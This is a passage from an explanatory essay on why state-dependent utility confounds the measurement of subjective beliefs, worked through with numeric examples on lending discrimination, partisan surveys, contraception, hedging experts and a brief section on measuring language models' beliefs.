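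Suppose the applicants belong to a minority group, and the officer wrongly believes that only half of them would repay. She doesn't dislike the group, and k is 1. Her odds are 8 to 3 after a good interview and 2 to 7 after a bad one, so her cutoffs are $0.375 and $3.50. Between these cutoffs she still approves 70% of applicants. The analyst infers a prior of 0.8 and concludes that k is 1/4, as if she demanded four times the usual profit before lending to these people. The analyst can't detect the mistake by introducing the credit score, because a k of 1/4 now gives a prior of 0.80 with or without the score. After every signal, she makes the same choices as a prejudiced officer who knows the true repayment rate.

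This is a serious problem for one of the method's main uses. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a manager who hires few minority applicants, either because he dislikes them or because he thinks fewer of them are qualified. Job tests should bring his hiring closer to the applicants' true quality. That quality will be lower if his beliefs explain the low hiring than if dislike does, but only if his beliefs about the group are accurate. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) showed in theory and in an experiment that researchers who overlook false beliefs will mistake their effects for dislike. Fewer than 7% of the papers they reviewed considered inaccurate beliefs. Their "isodiscrimination curves" show all the pairs of belief and preference that produce the same level of discrimination, much as our table of the wife's beliefs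 listed pairs that produce the same bets.

Bohren and colleagues also found that giving people accurate information reduced discrimination based on false beliefs. If we told the mistaken loan officer that 80% of such applicants repay, and she believed us, her cutoff after a good interview would fall from $0.375 to about $0.09. The prejudiced officer already knew the figure, so her cutoff wouldn't change.

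An analyst who knows the signal structure can check whether the officer understands how reliable her interviews are. If she does, the higher cutoff should be about 9.3 times the lower one. This ratio is the same for any prior and any k, so it can't be used to detect a mistaken prior. Experience might correct her prior, although she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

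### One husband, one signal

Tsakas points out that this method and his own use the same inputs. Each combines conditional probabilities for a second matter with its overall probability, and solves for the belief about the first. In the drug trial, the coin supplies the overall probability and the wife reports the conditional ones. With the loan officer, the approval rate supplies the overall probability, and we either know the conditional ones or infer them from a second source of information. Both methods assume that the agent agrees with the overall probability, which is easier to ensure for a coin toss than for the repayment rate of a group of strangers.

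Lu's method also needs many independent signals, which one husband's illness cannot provide. If his doctors run a test, we can learn almost nothing from a single favourable or unfavourable result about how often his wife expects a favourable one. Tsakas gives a coming presidential election as another example of this problem. We could pool the choices of many wives whose husbands have the same illness, but only by assuming that they share one prior and one utility function.

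Even for the loan officer, small samples give unreliable estimates of the prior. With 100 applicants, her approval rate will typically differ from 70% by about 5 percentage points, which shifts the inferred prior by about 0.09. With 2,500 applicants, the typical error in the inferred prior is about 0.02.

### Plans that depend on the news

Karni avoids frequencies by having the agent rank complete plans in advance. A plan, or *strategy*, specifies an action and a bet for each signal she might receive, and for receiving none. In one of his examples, a person waiting for a cholesterol test decides what diet, exercise and insurance to choose after each possible result. Karni calls the outcomes *effects* instead of states because the agent's actions can influence them. The value of a strategy is the sum, over signals x, of

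μ(x) × [Σ π(θ | x, a) × u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)],

where μ(x) is the probability of the signal, and a and b are the action and bet that the strategy assigns to it. The inner sum runs over effects θ, with π(θ | x, a) as the probability of each effect given the signal and action, and v(a) is what the action itself costs or pleases her.

To find a person's utilities, Karni looks for *constant utility bets*, whose payoffs exactly make up for the difference in utility between one effect and another. In the earlier example, the woman's utility is 50 + 2q if her husband recovers and q if he stays paralysed. Suppose a scan will show whether her help with his exercises would raise his chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.5, or only from 0.2 to 0.3. With no insurance, her help is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 units of utility after the first result and 0.1 × 50 = 5 after the second, minus the utility she loses through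 the effort. If she holds a policy that pays $50,000 for paralysis, her utility from the outcome is 50 either way, so her choice depends only on the effort of helping, which the scan doesn't affect.

An analyst can recognize a constant utility bet by this pattern without knowing the cost. Two such bets show how much a dollar is worth to her if he recovers compared with if he doesn't, and her ordinary bets then reveal her beliefs. We can also test the convention that equal sums of money have equal utility in every state by checking whether bets that pay the same sum for every effect show this pattern.

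His axioms still require that the relative value of different sums of money, given an effect, not depend on the news or the action. They also require the agent to rank bets the same way whether she receives no news or receives news she can't use to choose her bet. This makes her prior the average of her later probabilities.

The theorem gives a unique joint probability for signals and effects under each action, but it requires many constant utility bets and actions that change the probabilities of the effects. The wife in our main example has neither, since no bet in the range we have considered makes up for her husband's paralysis, and she can't influence his recovery. Karni's signals therefore make moral hazard more informative but don't replace it.

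### Choosing a menu, then choosing from it

Sometimes an agent is uncertain about what she herself will want. Someone who doesn't know whether she will feel like steak or salad tonight may prefer a restaurant that serves both. Economists call this a preference for flexibility, and they treat her possible moods as states that only she can observe.

Suppose a diner is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that serves only salad. She may think she is equally likely to want either dish, and gain 3 units of utility from getting the one she wants. Or she may think she will want steak with probability 1/4, and gain 6 units from steak when she wants steak and 2 from salad when she wants salad. Each restaurant has an expected value of 1.5 under both descriptions, so her choice of restaurant can't distinguish them. But if she orders steak on a quarter of her visits to a restaurant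 that serves both, the second description seems right.

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) generalizes this argument. Choices among menus alone determine neither the probabilities of the moods nor the relative scale of their utilities. Choice frequencies from menus determine the probabilities but not the scale. The two kinds of data together determine both, so we can say, for example, that getting the right dish matters three times as much to her in the steak mood. We can compare utility differences across moods but not utility levels, because a different constant can still be added to each mood's utility function.

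Two axioms connect the stages. If adding a dish makes a menu more attractive to the diner, she must sometimes order it. And if she sometimes orders a dish for any reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu more attractive. When only the first axiom holds, she has overlooked some of her future moods. For example, she might sometimes order fish but see no advantage beforehand in a restaurant that serves it. Her orders still show how often she is in the mood for fish, but her choices of menu can't show how much fish is worth to her when she is.

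These axioms require her to foresee the right moods, but not to give them the right probabilities. A diner who expects to want steak half the time but orders it on a quarter of her visits can satisfy both axioms. The theorem would assign her a belief of 1/4 and adjust her utilities to compensate, as happened with the mistaken loan officer. Ahn and Sarver argue that matching beliefs to observed choices is more compelling than assuming state-independent utility, because choice frequencies are at least a physical benchmark. That seems fair for repeated choices, such as what to order at a weekly dinner out, but less so for rare ones, such as choosing a retirement home.

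Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, identifies beliefs about future tastes from the first stage alone. A retailer signs a contract today that will let her choose the size of tomorrow's order from a menu. Only she will know whether demand is high or low, so the contract can't mention it, but the menu can depend on a public index of consumer confidence. Suppose the index is equally likely to be high or low. She is indifferent between adding 1 percentage point to her chance of getting a large order, should she want one, when confidence is high and adding 4 points when it is low. A large order is worth the same to her whenever demand is high, so this value cancels, and she must think high demand four times as likely when confidence is high. If a similar comparison for small orders shows that she thinks low demand four times as likely when confidence is low, then

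4m + (1 − m)/4 = 1,

where m is her probability of high demand given low confidence. So m is 0.2, and her probability of high demand given high confidence is 0.8.

Sadowski proves that, given the probabilities of the public states, beliefs and utility units are unique exactly when there are as many linearly independent conditional beliefs as relevant tastes. But this identifies the retailer's beliefs only if she accepts those probabilities. If she privately thought high confidence twice as likely as low, the same choices would imply that m was about 0.47. To infer the probabilities of the public states from choices too, Sadowski assumes that some prizes, such as a dollar instead of nothing, have the same value in every public state. This applies the usual convention to a few prizes rather than all, and Sadowski acknowledges that the strength of the agent's true tastes might still vary with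 the public state.

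## What the distinction changes when beliefs and values are measured

Suppose an expert who has seen all the wife's information puts the chance of recovery at 0.1, while she reports 0.9 under a scoring rule. Most economists would conclude that she had ignored the bad news, though her stakes alone could explain the report. Tsakas used this example in 2022 to describe a risk in research on *motivated beliefs*, which are beliefs that people distort towards what they want to be true. People are most tempted to distort their beliefs about things that matter to them, and they are also most likely to have stakes in those things.

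### Partisans

Supporters of election candidates tend to overrate their own candidate's chances. Tsakas suggests two reasons why the value of money to them might depend on who wins. If their candidate loses, they might move abroad, where their money buys less, or spend more to console themselves.

Ignoring these stakes could make motivated beliefs look stronger than they are, or hide them. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each give their own candidate a 0.6 chance of winning, so their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to each of them when their own candidate wins, both will report 0.69 under a scoring rule, and they will seem to differ by 38 points. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much when their candidate loses, both will report 0.5 and seem to agree.

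Partisans also disagree about settled facts, such as whether the deficit rose under President Clinton. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked whether people believe such answers or give them just to support their party. In two survey experiments, they offered some respondents small payments for correct answers, which cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When they also paid people for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

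Larger payments for correct answers can stop cheering, but they don't remove the effect of stakes. Suppose a respondent thinks a claim flattering to her party has a 0.3 chance of being true, and asserting it gives her five cents' worth of pleasure. If we pay x cents for a correct answer, asserting the claim is worth 0.3x + 5 to her and denying it is worth 0.7x, so she stops cheering once x exceeds 12.5. Now suppose she takes no pleasure in asserting the claim, but money is worth three times as much to her if the claim is true. Asserting it is then worth 0.9x and denying it 0.7x, so she asserts it however much we pay.

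The part of the gap that disappeared with payment was therefore probably cheering, since stakes can't affect an answer until there is money to win. The rest could be real disagreement, cheering that respondents valued more than the payments, or a distortion that the payments introduced. Bullock and colleagues' design can't distinguish these explanations, though a distortion would require an old deficit figure to change what a few cents are worth to someone, and it is hard to see why it would.

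Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, studied people's responses to news rather than their initial beliefs. The main sample was 987 Americans, recruited online in 2018, who passed attention checks. In one question, participants learned that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and guessed the rate in 2016. They earned chances of a $10 bonus for giving their *median*, the figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came either from a source that was always truthful or from one that never was, and participants rated how likely it was to have come from the truthful source.

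Someone who has just given her median has no reason to trust one message more than the other. Yet participants thought messages that favoured their own party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants trusted messages less than those that favoured their party and more than those that did not.

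Stakes may distort the reported median, as Tsakas objected, but that distortion would not produce the gap. Suppose a Republican thinks the murder rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 70, so her median is 55, and the bonus is worth twice as much to her if the rate is above 55. To maximize her expected utility, she should guess 58.75, because the weight below that figure (15 + 2 × 3.75 = 22.5) then equals the weight above it (2 × 11.25 = 22.5).

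She gives the answer only a 0.375 chance of being above 58.75. So if the two sources are equally likely and she hears "greater than", she should believe that the message is probably false. But the bonus is worth more to her if the message is true, and since the two weights are equal, her best rating is 0.5, the same as for "less than". The effect of the stakes on her ratings exactly offsets their effect on her guess, provided that the value of the bonus depends only on the answer and not on which source sent the message.

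The 9.1 points are therefore good evidence of motivated reasoning even if participants had stakes in the answers. But the guess of 58.75 is not her median, so we can't tell from the initial guesses how far apart the parties' beliefs were. This matters for Thaler's further claim that motivated reasoning helps to explain why people hold different beliefs.

Pleasure in supporting one's party would not cancel in this way, because someone might enjoy calling favourable news true without believing it. To check for this, Thaler asked half the participants for a second guess after the message. People who just liked to flatter their party would already have done so in their first guess. Participants were still more likely to follow a message when it favoured their party. This suggests that they found favourable messages more believable, although some may have changed their guesses only to be consistent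 with their ratings.

The experiment also asked participants how they had scored compared with 100 earlier participants. They put more trust in messages that they had done better than they thought. In a separate analysis, Thaler found this pattern only among men. Benoît and colleagues attributed most of the overconfidence in their experiment to deliberate overreporting. The two results are compatible, since people may exaggerate how good they think they are and also be too quick to believe praise.

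### How much illness changes the value of money

The ratio of 81 in the wife's case is an extreme illustration. *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) gives a sense of realistic stakes. It uses a long-running survey that repeatedly interviews older Americans, treats their answers about well-being as a proxy for utility, and compares how much illness lowers the well-being of people with high and low long-run incomes. If richer people lose more well-being when they fall ill, money makes less difference to the sick than to the healthy.

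They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of a person's chronic diseases went with a fall of 10% to 25% in the value of extra consumption. The table shows what someone with such stakes would report under a quadratic scoring rule, and includes the wife's ratio for comparison.

| Actual belief that she will stay healthy | Report if a dollar is worth 10% less in illness | Report if it is worth 25% less | Report if it is worth 81 times as much in health |
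|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

The ratios that Finkelstein and colleagues found imply a distortion of at most about seven percentage points. That could matter in a study of small biases, but it would not make a pessimist look like an optimist. The wife's stakes could still be much larger, since paralysis is worse than most chronic illness and she cares about her husband's health rather than her own.

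This method does not require knowing anyone's beliefs, because it compares people who are already healthy or ill. It measures utility first, as Ramsey hoped to do, and we could then divide by the result to find beliefs. But it assumes that answers about well-being mean the same thing whether people are sick or healthy. If sick people avoided the ends of the scale, the gap in reported well-being between rich and poor sick people would shrink even if money still mattered to them just as much.

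### Contraceptives

The economist Adeline Delavande measured beliefs and used them to infer values. For *Pill, Patch or Shot?* (Delavande, 2008), she asked women how likely they thought each method of birth control was to lead to outcomes such as pregnancy, a sexually transmitted disease or side effects. She combined their answers with the methods they had chosen and found that effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most.

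The women's beliefs were close to the true rates on average but varied widely. A woman who avoids the pill may not mind becoming pregnant, or she may think the pill often fails. A researcher who assumed every woman believed the official failure rates would mistake these differences in belief for differences in taste.

An example shows how an error in the belief affects the inferred utility. A woman is indifferent between two contraceptive methods that differ only in price and reliability. Method A costs $200 a year more than method B, and she believes that her risk of pregnancy in a year is 0.02 with A and 0.06 with B. Avoiding a pregnancy must therefore be worth 200 / 0.04 = $5,000 to her. The table shows what we would infer if she reported other risks.

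| Reported risk with A | Reported risk with B | Inferred value of avoiding a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | $5,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | $5,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | $10,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | $2,500 |

Adding the same amount to both risks does not change the inferred value, because only the difference between them matters. But if she halves that difference, the inferred value doubles. Because her choice of method affects whether she becomes pregnant, her choices show how much worse one outcome is than the other, as in the cases of moral hazard.

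Delavande used her estimates to simulate policies, and whether an error in the estimates matters depends on the policy. Suppose we wrongly infer a difference in risk of 0.02 and a value of $10,000. We will still correctly predict that a small subsidy for method A would make the woman choose it, because the product of the two numbers is still $200. But if a health campaign convinces her that the difference is really 0.08, she will pay up to 0.08 × $5,000 = $400 extra for A, while we will predict 0.08 × $10,000 = $800.

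When a researcher pools many women's answers, random errors also weaken the apparent link between beliefs and choices, so pregnancy seems to matter less to the women than it does. In a simple linear model, if random error accounts for half the variation in the reported differences in risk, the estimated importance of pregnancy will be half its true size.

Tsakas cites this research as an example of the identification problem, because women have stakes in whether they become pregnant. This would be a serious concern if a scoring rule had determined their pay, but surveys of this kind usually pay nothing for accuracy, so a respondent has no money to move between states. A woman might still understate the risk of her own method to justify her choice. If the woman in our example used A and reported its risk as 0.01, we would infer a value of $4,000.

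### Experts with hidden positions

People often take advice from experts who have money at stake in the question. Suppose a financial analyst gives a share a 0.7 chance of rising. Her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has half as much money. Unknown to us, she already owns the share, and will have $150,000 if it rises and $50,000 if it falls. A dollar is worth a third as much to her if the share rises as it is if the share falls. If we pay her small sums under a scoring rule, she will report odds of 7/3 × 1/3 = 7/9. That is a probability of 0.44, so an investor who copied her forecast would sell a share that she expects to rise.

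Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler first published *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, the analysis of experts' outside stakes mentioned earlier, in 1988. The problem is most extreme when the expert can trade freely. Suppose another analyst with the same beliefs and utility function has $100,000, and a market sells two kinds of 50-cent ticket, one paying $1 if the share rises and the other paying $1 if it falls. She does best by trading until she would have $140,000 if the share rises and $60,000 if it falls. A dollar's weight in her choices is then proportional to 0.7/140 if the share rises and 0.3/60 if it falls. These are equal, so she will report 0.5. If she gave the share a 0.9 chance of rising, she would trade until she would have $180,000 if it rose and $20,000 if it fell, and her report would again be 0.5, the market price.

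In 1995 Karni and Zvi Safra published *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities*. The analyst who secretly owns the share illustrates the basic difficulty. A colleague who gives the share a 0.44 chance of rising, and will have $100,000 whatever happens, would choose the same small bets as she does. If we know nothing about their wealth, we can't tell which of them thinks the share is more likely to rise.

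Jaffray and Karni proposed two ways around this in 1999. The first is to find out the hidden payments and then elicit the belief in the usual way. For example, we could offer the analyst gambles that count only if the share falls. With $50,000 in that state, she would value an even chance of gaining $30,000 at about $13,200. With $150,000, she would value it at about $14,300. If we knew her utility was logarithmic, we could calculate her wealth in each state from her answers. We would find that a dollar is worth three times as much to her if the share falls. We would then multiply her reported odds of 7/9 by 3 to recover 7/3.

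This works only when the hidden money is the sole reason her utility differs between states. If she also enjoyed every dollar three times as much in a rising market, she would value these gambles exactly as before, but the belief we inferred would be wrong. Tsakas considers the approach too restrictive because people often care about the state itself, and notes that it requires a lot of data.

Jaffray and Karni's other mechanism, like one that Karni published alone in the same year, relies on very large payments and assumes that utility is bounded. Suppose an analyst's utility for x thousand dollars, measured from some reference point, is x/(100 + |x|), which lies between −1 and 1. She thinks the share has a 0.7 chance of rising, and her existing position will leave her at x = 100 if the share rises and x = 0 if it falls. We elicit her belief with matching probabilities, but she loses the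 sum at stake if she does not win it.

| Sum she would win or lose | Belief we would infer |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.39 |
| $100,000 | 0.61 |
| $1 million | 0.70 |

As the sum grows, her existing position makes less and less difference. But this approach is expensive, and a bound on utility is not enough by itself. If we multiply a bounded utility function by 81 in one state, it is still bounded, and we can adjust the belief to fit the same choices. We also have to assume that the distance between the worst and best possible utility is the same in every state. That is a milder version of the assumption we were trying to avoid, and choices among acts can't confirm it either.

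Experimenters can also create hidden positions by paying the same person for a decision and for a forecast. A participant who will earn $10 if her partner cooperates may forecast that the partner won't, to earn something either way. Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann tested for this *hedging* in 2010, using a design that removes the opportunity to hedge by paying each participant for only one of the two tasks. They concluded that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. Many participants hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong.

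Thaler's participants faced a similar temptation. Someone who thought the answer was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 could expect 95 points for honestly guessing 10 and 75 for then rating the message. If she guessed 20 instead, she could expect 90 points for the guess but 100 for the rating, because she would be sure that the answer was not higher. In the first round, participants did not know that a rating would follow. Their guesses earned an average of 76.2 points in that round and 75.9 in later rounds, so they do not seem to have exploited the opportunity.

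Paying participants for only one task removes the positions that the experiment creates, but not those they already hold, such as a fund manager's shares.

### Language models

Similar problems arise with AI language models, whose choices researchers can collect easily but whose utilities nobody knows. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted an expected-utility model to choices by two older systems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about insurance claims and bets on urns. In simulations of the method, choices under uncertainty gave a precise estimate of how closely an agent follows expected utility. They gave very little information about beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could largely offset a change in the other. Helzner then added choices with known odds, which in principle separate utilities from beliefs if there is enough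 data. At realistic sample sizes, this narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the probabilities that models state are the ones that guide their actions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, what to do about it. They assumed no particular utility function. If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient, then also knowing the model's action should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Choices should also shift towards actions that suit illness as the stated probability rises. The actions did contain some extra information, though not much for the strongest models. Passing both tests would show only that the stated probabilities could be the ones that guide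 the model's actions. A model whose stated odds were always 81 times the odds that guided its actions could also pass, because the two would contain the same information and rise and fall together.

### When the usual assumption is harmless

For many purposes, researchers can assume state-independent utility without much risk. They can do so when predicting more bets of the same kind, because rival pairs of belief and utility imply the same choices. They can also do so when asking about something that has no plausible effect on the value of the prize, such as when a $10 prize depends on the murder rate in an earlier year.

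The assumption can also be harmless when people do have stakes, if the researcher is studying how their beliefs change. When utility is proportional to money, or the prize is fixed, stakes multiply the odds implied by a person's bets by the same number before and after she receives news, so they don't affect the ratio between the two. When the wife learned that her husband was taking the experimental drug, her actual belief in his recovery rose from 0.1 to 0.4, and the belief implied by her bets rose from 0.9 to 0.982. Both changes multiply the odds by six. A psychologist who compared odds would therefore measure her response to the news correctly, but one who compared percentage points would record a rise of 8 points instead of 30 and might conclude that she had barely reacted.

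If we need the belief itself, we can at least limit the error. Suppose we are confident that the prize is worth no more than k times as much to her in one state as in the other. Under a quadratic scoring rule or matching probabilities, her report can then differ from her actual belief by at most

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1).

The largest error is about 7 percentage points if k is 4/3, 17 points if k is 2, and 33 points if k is 4. If k is 81, it is 80 points, the same as the wife's error. A ratio of 81 distorts a belief of 0.1 more than any other belief.
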